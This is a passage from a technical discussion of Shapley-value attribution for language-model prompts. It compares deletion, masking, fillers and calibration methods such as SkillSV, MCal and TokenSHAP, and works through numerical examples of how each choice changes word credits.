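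Suppose an applicant's job appears in ten of a million records, and a developer changes the model's output for five of those ten. The model's output is the same for the other 999,995 records. But when the job is the only feature kept, v(S) is the average output over the ten records, and half of those outputs have changed.

Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict income and built in a dependence on sex. They then retrained it to reverse that dependence for unlikely inputs, without changing its prediction for more than 99% of test cases. The credit for sex fell below zero under the baseline and interventional formulas. It fell by more than half under two estimates of the observational formula, and only slightly under the joint-baseline formula.

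The result is weaker evidence against observational credit than it looks. The attack on one of the two estimates altered the surrogate model that computes v(S), which is part of the explainer's own tool. An auditor who trains a surrogate on the model's outputs for real data would avoid this problem. For the other estimate, the density classifier's output was never allowed to fall below 0.01, so even absurd inputs kept some weight, and many small weights can add up. Neither problem affects the theoretical point about rare inputs.

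### Missingness bias

Removing parts of an input can distort attribution scores even when nobody has manipulated the model. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by the traces that removal leaves in the input, rather than by the loss of information. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain et al., 2022) describes it in image classifiers, where blacked-out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes. With this bias, LIME explanations were hard to tell from random ones.

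One can measure the shift by counting how often the model chooses each class. Let P(c) be the share of intact inputs for which it chooses class c, and Q(c) the share after removal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log( P(c) / Q(c) )

with the sum running over the classes. It is zero if the shares are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model that chooses each of four answers 25% of the time starts choosing one of them 52% of the time and splits the rest evenly. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.15, or 0.17 if P and Q change places.

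A positive divergence doesn't always indicate a problem. If 60% of patients are healthy, a doctor who can't see any symptoms does best by guessing "healthy" every time, so the predicted shares go from 60/40 to 100/0 only because information is missing. The measure is easier to interpret when the classes are equally common, because then no guess is better than another. It can also miss real problems, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the shares.

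How much a shift damages Shapley values depends on its form. Suppose the marks of removal add an amount to the score that depends only on how many players are missing. By symmetry, this amount changes every player's Shapley value equally. If it raises the score of the prompt with all n players missing by d, each value falls by d/n. The ranking stays the same, but a small positive value can turn negative.

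In the film review, "not" had a credit of 0.475 and "good" had −0.075. If removing one word or both raises the probability of "negative" by 0.10, each credit falls by 0.05, to 0.425 for "not" and −0.125 for "good".

A shift that depends on the remaining words does more harm. Suppose the mark of removal matters only when it comes before "good", perhaps because the gap resembles a missing "not", and raises that one score from 0.05 to 0.25. The credit for "not" falls to 0.375, while the credit for "good" rises from a negative value to 0.025. The average bias over many prompts can't distinguish this case from the harmless one.

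### Training the model on text with gaps

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues removed words from inputs one by one and found that models often kept their answer, with high confidence, even when the few remaining words made no sense to people. A coalition can therefore get a high score even if a reader would find no reason for the answer in it.

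Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, asked why it should matter that inputs are unlike the model's data. A common complaint was that one can't tell whether a score falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the words changed the output.

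Their own objection is based on people's expectation that credit describes what the model learned from data. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words, with explanations that compare each word with a special mask token. The mask never appeared in training, so the data don't determine the model's output for it. That output depends largely on settings such as the random numbers training started from, and it affects the credit of every word.

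This is a good reason to distrust the credit if the question is what models of a certain kind learn. It is a weaker reason for someone interested in one deployed model, because the accidents of its training are part of that model. Even then, the model's response to a mask may reveal little about its response to ordinary text.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They used accuracy to measure how strange the altered text was to the model. Accuracy held up best with mask tokens and with attention masking, which stops the model from reading the removed positions. Averaging over words proposed by another language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. This result shows a weakness of the measure, because a proposed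 word can fit its sentence well and still point to the wrong label, which lowers accuracy even though the text isn't strange.

Their remedy was to train models on batches in which each example appeared twice with the same label, once intact and once with most of its words removed. Accuracy on text with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

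The training also changed how much words seemed to matter. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. When they used random search, confidence fell less in the retrained models than in the ordinary ones on every dataset reported in their main comparison, with a difference of up to 24 points. Part of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary models therefore seems to have come from how those models reacted to unfamiliar text.

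But training on masked text also changes the value function being computed. A model that often sees partial text with the original label learns to predict the label from whatever words remain. If it learns this perfectly, it outputs p(y | x_S), which is the observational value for a very good model. In the two-feature example, such a model would output 1 when X2 = 1 and X1 is masked, and X2 would get its 1/4 again. The training replaces arbitrary behaviour on masked text with behaviour learned from correlations in the data. That may well be an improvement, but the credit is no longer interventional credit for the original model.

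### Correcting the outputs instead

Retraining is expensive, and most users of a commercial language model can't do it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model as it is and correct its logits. If z is the list of logits for the possible answers, their method, MCal, computes

z′ = Wz + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected output for damaged input predicts the model's own answer to the intact input. In the preferred version they fit a separate correction for each fraction of missing words.

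For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" at rates from 0 to 90% and measured missingness bias with a KL divergence averaged over those rates.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on damaged text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
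| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

On MedQA, deletion barely helped and fine-tuning slightly increased the bias. On MedMCQA, fine-tuning reduced the bias by about a fifth, while deletion increased it. These results contrast with the success Hase and colleagues had with retraining, although the models, tasks and measures differ. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that MCal benefits from using a specialised correction at each rate, while a single retrained model has to cover all of them. When they used one correction for every rate, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

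The very low figures for MCal are also less surprising than they look, because the fitting procedure comes close to forcing the bias measure down, whether or not the credit for individual words improves. Fitting the constants in b with the usual classifier loss makes the average corrected probability of each answer equal the share of intact questions that received it. The bias measure compares almost the same quantities, but it counts chosen answers instead of averaging probabilities.

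The constants alone can't change which words rank highest if the score is a logit. They add an amount that depends only on the number of missing words, and exact Shapley values divide that amount equally among the words. Any change in the ranking must come from W, which rescales and mixes the logits.

There is little direct evidence on how correction affects explanations for text. The main figure on explanation quality concerns brain scans, where the parts of the image that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after correction. The text evidence consists of selected MedQA questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. In one, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance after correction and the anatomical term "suprapubic" lost some. The old ranking could still have described the model's behaviour correctly, even if the new one looks better to a doctor. Sridhar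 and colleagues call for expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

As with retraining, credits computed after the correction describe the corrected model. They describe the model people use only if the correction is also applied when it answers their questions. The method also needs the logits, which some commercial services don't provide.

### What counts as an ordinary prompt?

The repairs for tabular data assume that one can identify ordinary inputs. For a language model, the reference might be its pretraining text, the conversations used to train it as an assistant, or the prompts people send it. These differ greatly. For example, sentence fragments are common on the web but rare in carefully written instructions.

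The problem is hardest for a system prompt that a developer writes once and places before every conversation, because there is no collection of similar prompts from which to estimate a density or train a detector. Prompts built from a template are easier, because earlier prompts provide real examples of the text that fills each slot.

One could use a language model to compute the probability of the altered prompt, but the result depends heavily on length. If each token of a 100-token prompt has a probability of 1/20, the whole prompt has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. Deleting 20 tokens makes it about 10²⁶ times more probable if the other tokens keep their probabilities. A density threshold would then favour short fragments over the original prompt, and joint-baseline values would mostly reflect length. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but an intact prompt full of product codes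 may still get a lower score than a garbled one made of common words.

ManifoldShap is also difficult to use with text because randomly drawn words seldom form a sensible prompt. If one draw in a million does, each coalition needs about a million draws for a single usable score. Generating text to fit the gap would avoid the unusable draws, but the generated text would depend on the words that remain.

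A more practical standard for a system prompt is whether a developer might have written the altered version. If the prompt is a list of independent instructions, leaving one out usually gives another reasonable prompt, while leaving out single words usually doesn't. Removing a whole sentence can also fail the test, for example if that sentence explains what "it" means in "Keep it under 100 words". This standard relies on judgement and gives no density for a formula, but it helps in choosing the players.

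Familiar text isn't necessarily neutral, either. A model may have been trained on many school exercises with blanks like the one in "The film was ___ good". The blank then indicates that a word is missing, and perhaps which word. Using familiar text as the replacement makes arbitrary outputs less likely, but the replacement still carries meaning.

The same caution applies to better models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, and larger, more recent models may handle broken text better. But they often do this by inferring what is missing. In "Half the audience left early. The film was ___ good", a capable model may infer "not" and still give "negative" a high probability. The word "not" would then get little credit, even if the model relied on it in the original sentence.

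## Deleting text from the prompt

Deletion removes the absent players from the prompt and joins the remaining text. It is the easiest replacement operator to use because it needs no baseline text, no second language model and no access to the model's weights. It also adds no words that the prompt's author didn't write. But a shortened prompt differs from the original in several ways besides the missing information, and the Shapley values don't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the missing information.

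### What a deletion changes

A prompt might contain three sentences: "Use the attached price list. If an item is missing from it, write 'unknown'. Round every price to the nearest euro." Someone deletes the first sentence to find out how much the model relies on it.

The deletion removes the mention of a source for the prices, as intended. But "it" in the second sentence now refers to nothing, which leaves unclear what an item might be missing from. If the answer gets worse, the damaged second sentence may be part of the reason.

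Deleting text also shortens the prompt. That hardly matters here, but an agent's instruction file can run to many pages, and a model may follow a short file better than a long one regardless of what was deleted. Deletion also changes the distance between remaining tokens, which in most current language models partly determines how much one token influences another. Deleting ten tokens from the middle of a prompt brings everything after the gap ten places closer to everything before it.

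Deletion is most likely to break the grammar when the players are small. Removing the whole third sentence leaves the rest grammatical, but removing only "to" and "nearest" leaves "Round every price the euro". Even when the remaining text is grammatical, the comparison can be unfair. Without its last three words, "Refund all orders except gift cards" becomes an instruction to refund everything. As with "not" in the film review, the shortened text has a different meaning, and nothing in it shows that words are missing. The score then measures the model's response to the new meaning rather than to a lack of information about gift cards.

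Deleting single tokens can also change how the tokenizer divides the remaining text. In *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, Mohammadi (2024) notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split "flights" into "fl" and "ights". Deleting "fl" leaves "ights", which the tokenizer may then divide differently. Leftover spaces can cause the same problem. If "not" is deleted but the spaces on both sides of it stay, "good" follows a double space and may become a different token. Using whole words as players and removing extra spaces avoids most of this.

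### Hiding a token without moving the others

Anyone who can run the model's weights can mask attention to a token instead of deleting it. In each layer, a language model updates its representation of a token by taking a weighted average over that token and the ones before it. Attention masking sets the hidden token's weight to zero and rescales the rest. The other tokens keep their positions, and the text on either side of the hidden token does not have to be joined and tokenised again.

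The block has to cover every layer and every later token. If it only stops the last token of the prompt from attending to "not", that token may still pick up the negation from "good", whose representation may already include it.

If a mask blocks all attention to the removed tokens, the model computes the same thing as it would for the shortened prompt, except that the distances between the remaining tokens differ. The difference between the masked and shortened prompts' scores is therefore the effect of moving the remaining text. If the full prompt scores 0.90, the masked prompt 0.60 and the shortened prompt 0.55, the move accounts for 0.05 of the total fall of 0.35.

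Masking doesn't repair grammar or dangling references, since the model still has to interpret "The film was good" or an "it" that refers to a missing price list. It also has a mixed record against missingness bias, as Sridhar and colleagues' medical tests showed. Most commercial services don't offer masking, so their users have to choose between deletion and some kind of replacement text.

### Deleting tokens and deleting sentences

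Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP builds a shortened prompt by joining the tokens or longer pieces in the coalition. It scores the coalition by how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. Parts of the user's request are among the players, so "Write a poem about the sea" may become "a about sea" or "Write the".

Many fragments of a prompt that asks for a poem will get the same kind of reply, such as a request for clarification, which shares few words with a poem. These fragments all score low, so the credit goes mainly to the words that make the prompt intelligible. Knowing which words those are is useful, but it explains little about how each word shaped the poem.

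When an attribution relies on one answer per shortened prompt, a word can also gain or lose credit because the model happened to phrase an answer differently. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* proposes a way to measure sensitivity to each token that accounts for this variation.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. The average gap in importance was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 for a language model that rated the words directly. Importance scores drawn at random produced a gap of 0.017, although they should produce none on average. If that figure reflects noise, TokenSHAP's gap is only about twice as large.

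The test also favours deletion, because removing an inserted word repairs the prompt, while removing an original one damages it. A method that measured only damage to the prompt would therefore pass the test.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoids much of the damage by deleting whole sentences. It divides a context, such as a retrieved article, into sentences and removes random sets of them, but leaves the user's question intact. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability of the original response from which sentences remain, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The weights serve as the credits, and they would be Banzhaf values, not Shapley values, if the model were fitted to every subset without the penalty.

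A context with half of its sentences missing still consists of grammatical sentences, and the model can process it. However, deleting a sentence can break references in those that remain. If an article introduces "Dr Okafor" in one sentence and calls her "she" in the next, deleting the first makes the second nearly useless. The first sentence then gets credit for the second one's content as well as its own.

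### Deleting only what can go

Li and colleagues designed their method, SkillSV, to prevent this kind of breakage in agent skills. A program first divides the skill into units without using a language model. Each top-level list item and its sub-items form one unit, and each script or reference file is a separate unit. Headings aren't players, and a heading stays as long as any unit below it does.

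The program then applies nine rules to find which units depend on which others. A unit depends on another if, for example, it links to that unit, uses a symbol defined there, or continues a table whose header is there. SkillSV evaluates only dependency-closed coalitions, which contain everything that their members depend on. If an instruction mentions OUTPUT_PATH and a script defines it, every coalition that includes the instruction also includes the script. Li and colleagues don't rewrite the remaining text to repair broken coalitions, because the score would then include the effect of the rewriting.

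The rules rely on visible signs such as links and symbols, so an item that begins "In that case" can still remain after the case it refers to is deleted. But the rules should prevent the most obvious failures, such as an agent searching for a script that is no longer there.

Restricting the coalitions changes what the credit means. Suppose neither the script nor the instruction adds anything alone, but together they raise the success rate by 0.30. Ordinary Shapley values would give 0.15 to each. Under SkillSV, the script has to enter first, so it gets 0 and the instruction gets 0.30. A developer who deleted the script because of its zero would lose the entire gain. In their pruning tests, Li and colleagues remove a unit together with the units that depend on it. This prevents broken references in the remaining skill, but the gain is still lost because removing the script also removes the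 instruction.

The rule for drawing orders also matters. SkillSV keeps a section's units together where dependencies allow, and chooses at random among the blocks that can come next. If y depends on x and z is independent of both, it draws the order z, x, y half the time and each of the other two permitted orders a quarter of the time. Giving all three orders equal weight could change the credits.

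The artificial skills mentioned earlier, with redundant and complementary pairs, also contained a harmful unit and one with no effect. SkillSV also recovered these two roles, while a language model that judged the units one by one gave inconsistent ratings. This is a good test of the calculation because the correct pattern is known in advance, but it doesn't test deletion, since nobody knows beforehand how an agent will react to a real skill with parts missing.

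### Separating content from length

Deleting a unit removes its content and also shortens the prompt. To separate the two effects, SkillSV computes credits under two operators. One deletes the absent units. The other, called padding, puts a neutral placeholder with the same number of tokens in the place of each. Li and colleagues define three quantities for a unit:

- Content value: its credit with padding.
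- Net effect: its credit with deletion.
- Context cost: its content value minus its net effect.

Suppose an instruction has a credit of 0.06 with padding and 0.01 with deletion, so its context cost is 0.05. The instruction helps the agent more than filler of equal length does, but most of that benefit disappears when the alternative is a shorter prompt. Judged by deletion alone, the instruction would seem nearly worthless. The two credits together suggest shortening it while keeping its content. If the context cost is proportional to length and a rewrite keeps the same content in a third of the words, the net effect rises from 0.01 to about 0.043.

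Differences this small are hard to measure. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues drew 12 orders and ran each on eight tasks. If every task ends in success or failure, a unit's estimated credit is a multiple of 1/96, or about 0.01. A net effect of 0.01 then corresponds to one changed outcome, and a context cost of 0.05 to about five. They sensibly treat a unit as unresolved if its confidence interval includes zero.

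The interpretation also requires the placeholder to affect the agent only by taking up space. The sum of the context costs shows how much depends on this. Write m for the skill's opening description, which triggers its use and is present in every coalition they use for the other units. Both operators produce the same full skill, so if one adds up the credits of all the other units, the score of the full skill cancels and leaves

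Σ context cost = v_del(m) − v_pad(m)

The right-hand side compares the agent's success rate when given the description alone with its rate when the description is followed by a document full of placeholders. Neither prompt contains an actual instruction. If the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with the first prompt and 40% with the second, the method divides a context cost of 0.10 among the units. The placeholders may have lowered success by taking up space, but they may also have confused the agent or led it to search for missing text. In that case, the real instructions might not have the same effect.

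Li and colleagues state that their interpretation depends on neutral placeholders, but they do not show that theirs are neutral. An easy check would be to run the description with several placeholders of equal length but different wording. If the scores differ, the wording matters and the context cost is not due to length alone.

Their only direct comparison of padding and deletion used OfficeQA, the benchmark of questions about office documents, where the skill had 25 units. The two operators gave measurably different credits, but the differences covered a much narrower range than the deletion credits themselves, so the choice of operator had a limited effect for that skill. This is mildly reassuring about deletion when the units are complete instructions, but it is one skill and one agent. Both operators also withhold the same instructions, so the comparison would not reveal a distortion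 that they share.

### Results on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks: LiveMath (multiple-choice questions about mathematical theorems), SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet edits), ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated environment) and OfficeQA. For each benchmark, they used the best skill written by any of four automatic optimisers.

One test removed units of the skill from lowest to highest credit and measured how the remaining skill scored on new tasks. A better ranking should keep the score high for longer, so each run was summarised by the area under its score curve. Across the four benchmarks combined, SkillSV's area exceeded that of leave-one-out by 0.026, the language-model judge by 0.049, and random removal by 0.082. The paper reports that none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero, but does not give their limits. If the horizontal axis runs from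 0 to 1, a difference of 0.026 means that the score averaged 2.6 percentage points higher during removal.

SkillSV's advantage over leave-one-out may come partly from having more data. All the leave-one-out totals in the paper, and the limits of their confidence intervals, are multiples of 1/8. This suggests that the leave-one-out credits came from only eight tasks, while SkillSV used eight tasks for each of 12 orders. With eight tasks, removing a unit that matters on one task in 20 will usually change nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the many leave-one-out credits of zero to redundant units that mask each other, but a small sample would also produce them.

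Small samples affect SkillSV too. To save computation, it stops adding units in an order once the partial skill scores within 0.05 of the full one on the same eight tasks, and gives the remaining units zero for that order. On ALFWorld, the agent succeeded on 90% of tasks with only the description and on 95% with the full skill, so the partial skill must often have tied the full one early. The ALFWorld credits sum to 0.052, or five outcomes out of 96. Li and colleagues found that the top tenth of the ALFWorld units held all the credit, but with so few outcomes to divide, most units were bound to get little or nothing.

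In a second test, an editor received the credits and rewrote each skill once. Its instructions were to protect valuable units, remove harmful or useless ones, and compress those that took up a lot of context. The table shows the gain from the original skill's content, in percentage points, and the effect of the rewrite on a separate set of tasks.

| Benchmark | Gain from content | Tokens kept | Change in score (95% interval) |
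|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 15.0 | 96% | −4.8 (−14.5 to +4.8) |
| OfficeQA | 19.8 | 80% | +1.2 (−7.0 to +9.3) |
| SpreadsheetBench | 50.0 | 57% | 0.0 (−5.0 to +5.0) |
| ALFWorld | 5.0 | 42% | −1.6 (−9.4 to +4.7) |

On average, the new skills kept 69% of the tokens and scored 1.3 points lower. Li and colleagues call the compression lossless because no change was statistically significant. The SpreadsheetBench result supports that claim well, as even the lower limit of the interval leaves nine tenths of the gain. For LiveMath and ALFWorld, the lack of a significant change is very weak evidence, because the intervals are so wide that the rewrite could have lost nearly all of the gain or more.

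The test also provides little evidence about padding. Only OfficeQA had credits under both operators, so the editor had no measured context costs on the other three benchmarks. Li and colleagues don't compare the result with that of an editor asked to shorten the skill without seeing credits. Skills written by automatic optimisers may contain enough repetition for such an editor to do just as well.

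### Token noise

Mohammadi reported a finding that seems to show language models making decisions for absurd reasons. The prompt asked Llama-2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to choose between flight A, which cost $400 and took seven hours, and flight B, which cost $600 and took five. Nearly every word or phrase was a player, and the score was the probability of choosing A. Mohammadi replaced each absent player with an underscore between spaces. This is a fixed filler rather than deletion, but the finding raises the same question about what removal does.

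In the largest model, the words with the largest credits, ignoring sign, were "flights" in the opening sentence and "Flight" in the names of the two options. The opening "The" got almost as much credit as the price of flight B. The price of flight A got 2.8% of the total. Mohammadi found this pattern in all three models and calls it "token noise", meaning that words with little information have a large influence on the decision.

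Some of this influence exists even when nothing is deleted. Mohammadi also made small changes to complete prompts, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" and "Costs" with "Priced at", and these shifted the probabilities considerably. One rewording with the same meaning almost doubled the probability of flight B. In a similar prompt, adding blank lines after the question raised that probability from near zero to above 0.6 for some numbers of lines, with no regular pattern. These prompts have no missing words, so the model really is sensitive to details that should not matter.

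However, that doesn't validate the credits of individual words. If a blank line can change the answer, so can the change in layout from removing any word, and part of each word's credit may come from this general instability. Such effects could cancel in a sum of signed credits, but Mohammadi took absolute values before computing the shares. The effects therefore add up, and dozens of minor words can together get a larger share than two prices.

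A word that is redundant in the full prompt can be informative in a fragment. When most of the text consists of underscores, the reader learns from "flights" that the question is about travel, and a price means little without that word. Shapley values average over many prompts of this kind, so words that establish the topic receive higher values.

Mohammadi's later experiments with newer models show this. In one task for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, flight A cost $200 and took five hours, while flight B cost $350 and took two hours. The score was the log-odds of choosing A, and Mohammadi again replaced absent words with underscores. The table compares each value's Shapley credit with its leave-one-out effect in the complete prompt.

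| Value | Shapley credit | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (A) | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| 5 hours (A) | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| $350 (B) | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| 2 hours (B) | −0.37 | −2.31 |

All four leave-one-out effects have the expected sign. A's low price and B's high price favour A, and the travel times favour B. The Shapley credits are much smaller, and the one for $350 has the wrong sign. The four values together received only 11.2% of the credit in absolute terms, even though removing any one of them from the full prompt changes the output considerably.

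Odd results still appear with the complete prompt. The "or" in the instruction to answer "A" or "B" had a leave-one-out effect of −3.06, larger than that of any price or travel time. The gap may cause this, since no one asking about flights would write an instruction with an underscore between the two letters.

Mohammadi tested whether using an underscore as the replacement caused the low share of credit given to prices and travel times. With the underscore, their median share was 19.1% for Qwen 3.8 27B on sixteen flight questions. Using random tokens or an empty string, which deletes the text, and measuring the score on other scales gave medians between 16.4% and 24.6%. Grouping each value with the words around it, as in "costs $200", raised the share to 40.8%, and treating all the other words as a single player raised it to 64.7%. The division into players mattered far more than the choice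 between an underscore and deletion.

This rules out the underscore as the main cause, but removal itself could still be, because deletion, underscores and random tokens all leave the prompt fragmented. A stable total for four values also doesn't show that each word's credit was stable.

In the same experiments, when one flight was better in price or travel time and no worse in the other respect, all four models chose it with a probability above 0.9, so they do use this information. Token noise is therefore best understood as a mixture of real sensitivity to wording and an effect of averaging over fragments. The published shares don't separate the two, and they don't support the conclusion that a model's choice has little to do with the flights' prices and travel times.

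### When someone will actually cut the text

Many of these objections matter less if the user plans to delete the text. When a developer drops a paragraph from a system prompt, the prompt gets shorter, positions shift, and perhaps an "it" no longer refers to anything. The score should include the effects of these changes because they result from the deletion. Padding would instead measure the effect of replacing the paragraph with placeholders, which the developer doesn't intend to do.

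For one planned cut, though, the leave-one-out effect measures exactly the change the developer is considering, while the Shapley value averages it with the effects of making the same cut in prompts that nobody will use. If the developer plans to cut five paragraphs, the best test is to run the prompt without those five. Shapley values are more useful earlier, for finding candidates to test when there are fifty paragraphs and too many combinations to try.

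Deletion is also the natural choice for prompts that software assembles from optional parts. A support system might include a customer's order history only if there is one, add between zero and five retrieved documents, and list whichever tools are available that day. Removing one of these parts produces a prompt that the system might well have sent. Even small coalitions of these parts resemble real inputs, which is rarely true when the players are words.

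Deletion is a poor choice when the text gives a value that can vary but can't be absent. Every flight has a price, so a traveller who asks how much the price mattered probably wants to know what the model would have chosen at a different price. Deleting the price instead tests what the model chooses when it isn't given one. The same applies to a patient's age in a medical record or the deadline in a contract, where the useful comparison is with another value.

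## Putting a fixed filler in place of the text

A fixed filler is the same whatever text it replaces. It can be a special token, a punctuation mark, a vector or an ordinary phrase. If it has as many tokens as the text it replaces, it avoids the changes in length and position that deletion causes.

Unlike deletion, a filler also shows that something is missing. The gap in "The film was ___ good" could have held "not" or "really", so a model may assign a lower probability to the review being positive. But the visible gap can also cause missingness bias.

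The next table adds a filler to the earlier example. Both rows use invented scores.

| Operator | v(both) | v("not") | v("good") | v(none) | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.075 |
| Fixed filler | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The filler raises the score of each one-word prompt by 0.10. For each word, one of these increases adds 0.05 to its credit and the other subtracts 0.05, so they cancel. The score with both words missing rises by 0.05, which lowers each word's credit by 0.025. The two operators therefore give similar credits even though all three altered prompts score differently. Because differences in the scores can cancel in this way, it is worth comparing the scores as well as the credits.

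### Mask tokens in encoders and decoders

BERT, an encoder model from 2018, was trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. A special mask token marked each hidden word, and RoBERTa was trained the same way, as H2O.ai's glossary entry *mask token* describes. For these models, the token has a learned meaning, roughly "a word belongs here".

BERT was trained with the mask token, but the token is not neutral, because BERT may infer the missing word from the context. A Shapley calculation also includes prompts in which nearly every word is masked, whereas training hid only a fraction of the words in each passage.

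Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, studied a system that classifies a text many times, masking a different random 80% of the words each time, and takes the most common label. This makes it harder for an attacker to change the result by altering a few words. Wang and Jia fine-tuned BERT on masked text for this purpose, and the deployed classifier only receives masked text, so the usual objection that masking produces unfamiliar inputs has little force here.

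Most current chat models are decoder-only, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. They generally have no mask token with a trained meaning. If someone types "[MASK]", the tokenizer splits it into a few ordinary tokens, which the model may treat as a placeholder in a form, an exercise to complete, or stray text from a web page about BERT.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how small changes in a prompt's format affect 50 open models. They replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a model) of absent words with what they describe as a mask token. They rejected zero vectors and average vectors because these can act as signals, as black or grey spots do in an image. They also rejected blurring, which leaves part of an image's information in place. They argue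 that a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts".

But the tokens they list are not trained mask tokens. They used the model's unknown-text token where they could, and otherwise its padding token, which in several models is the end-of-text token.

| Models | What stands for an absent word |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, InternLM2-7B | Token for unknown text |
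| Llama-3-8B | Reserved token, used as padding |
| Most Qwen models | End-of-text token, used as padding |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Padding token for image input |
| First-generation OLMo models | Padding token |
| OLMo 2 models | End-of-text token, used as padding |

Each of these fillers has a drawback. Modern tokenizers can build almost any string from smaller pieces, so a model may hardly ever encounter the unknown token in training. Padding brings short inputs up to a common length, and software normally masks it from the model, whereas a filler has to stay visible. A reserved token's vector may never have been adjusted in training, which would make it about as arbitrary as a zero vector. An end-of-text token usually separates unrelated documents, so in the middle of a sentence it may weaken the connection between the words on either side.

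The filler also differs between models in the same family. Qin and colleagues report that larger models are less sensitive to format, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models mostly fit this pattern, with scores falling from 1.668 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.406 at 32 billion. The one exception is a small rise from 1.484 to 1.499 between 4 and 8 billion parameters, where the filler also changes from the end-of-text token to the image token. This may be a coincidence, since the scores of the base versions fall slightly between the same two sizes. Still, a comparison between models should use the same filler wherever their vocabularies allow it.

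Qin and colleagues compute interactions, the joint effects of sets of words, instead of Shapley values. For the film review, the joint effect of "not" and "good" is v(both) − v("not") − v("good") + v(none). Each word's Shapley value is the change from v(none) when only that word is kept, plus half the joint effect. The joint effect is 0.75 with deletion and 0.60 with the filler, a much larger difference than the Shapley values show.

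They prove that the interactions add up to the model's exact score on every masked prompt, and treat this as evidence that interactions reflect how the model reasons. The proof is pure algebra, so it holds even for a filler that confuses the model. They also take from earlier work the result that only a few interactions matter. This result does depend on the filler, because it assumes that the model performs well on masked inputs and that its confidence doesn't drop sharply as more words are masked.

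### Spaces, dots, vectors and phrases

Wang and Jia computed baseline Shapley values to compare with their own method, using the mask token as the baseline for BERT and a space token for Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. A space adds very little meaning, but many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into fewer tokens, so replacing a long passage with spaces may come close to deleting it.

An ellipsis is ordinary punctuation that every language model has been trained on. Writers use it to mark omitted text, but also to show hesitation. "The film was ... good" can sound reluctant, so a classifier might score it as more negative for a reason unrelated to the missing word.

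The text masker in the SHAP library lets users choose the mask token and has no fixed default for it. Another setting, which defaults to "auto", controls whether consecutive mask tokens collapse into one. If they do, a missing paragraph leaves a single mask token and the prompt gets much shorter. Anyone reporting SHAP values for a prompt should therefore state the mask token and the collapse setting as well as the library.

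The example in SHAP's *Using a custom masker* fills each absent column of a table with zero by multiplying it by zero. But zero can be a meaningful value. An age of zero, for example, describes a newborn rather than a person whose age is absent. In a language model, neither a zero vector nor the average of all token vectors normally corresponds to a token. Using either one also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

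PIZZA, an open-source library from the interpretability company Leap, can replace each token (a word or word fragment) with the token whose vector is nth closest to its own, with a token the user chooses, or with nothing. It changes one piece at a time or works down from large chunks to small ones, so its scores aren't Shapley values.

Close neighbours often share most of the original word's meaning, so using them as replacements would make an important word look unimportant. Opposites can also be close neighbours, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. For closed models, PIZZA has to use the tokenizer and embeddings of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to find the neighbours. Leap acknowledges that this may hide important subtleties.

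When a player is as long as an instruction, a neutral phrase can replace it. For example, "Refund all orders except gift cards" might become "Follow the shop's refund policy". The prompt stays grammatical, but the phrase is itself an instruction, and if the prompt contains no policy, the model's output may be a request for one. SkillSV's length-matched placeholders avoid giving a new instruction but look less natural.

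### Every filler sets up a contrast

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Answer formally", and the score is the share of replies that readers judge formal. Suppose also that this share is 0.95 with the instruction, 0.80 with a blank in its place, and 0.10 with "Answer casually" in its place. The instruction then gets credit of 0.15 against the blank and 0.85 against the opposite instruction.

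Both numbers are correct. The first measures how much the instruction adds, which is little because the model is formal by default. A developer needs this number to decide whether to keep the instruction. The second measures how strongly the model responds to a request about tone, which a developer needs to know when choosing between two house styles.

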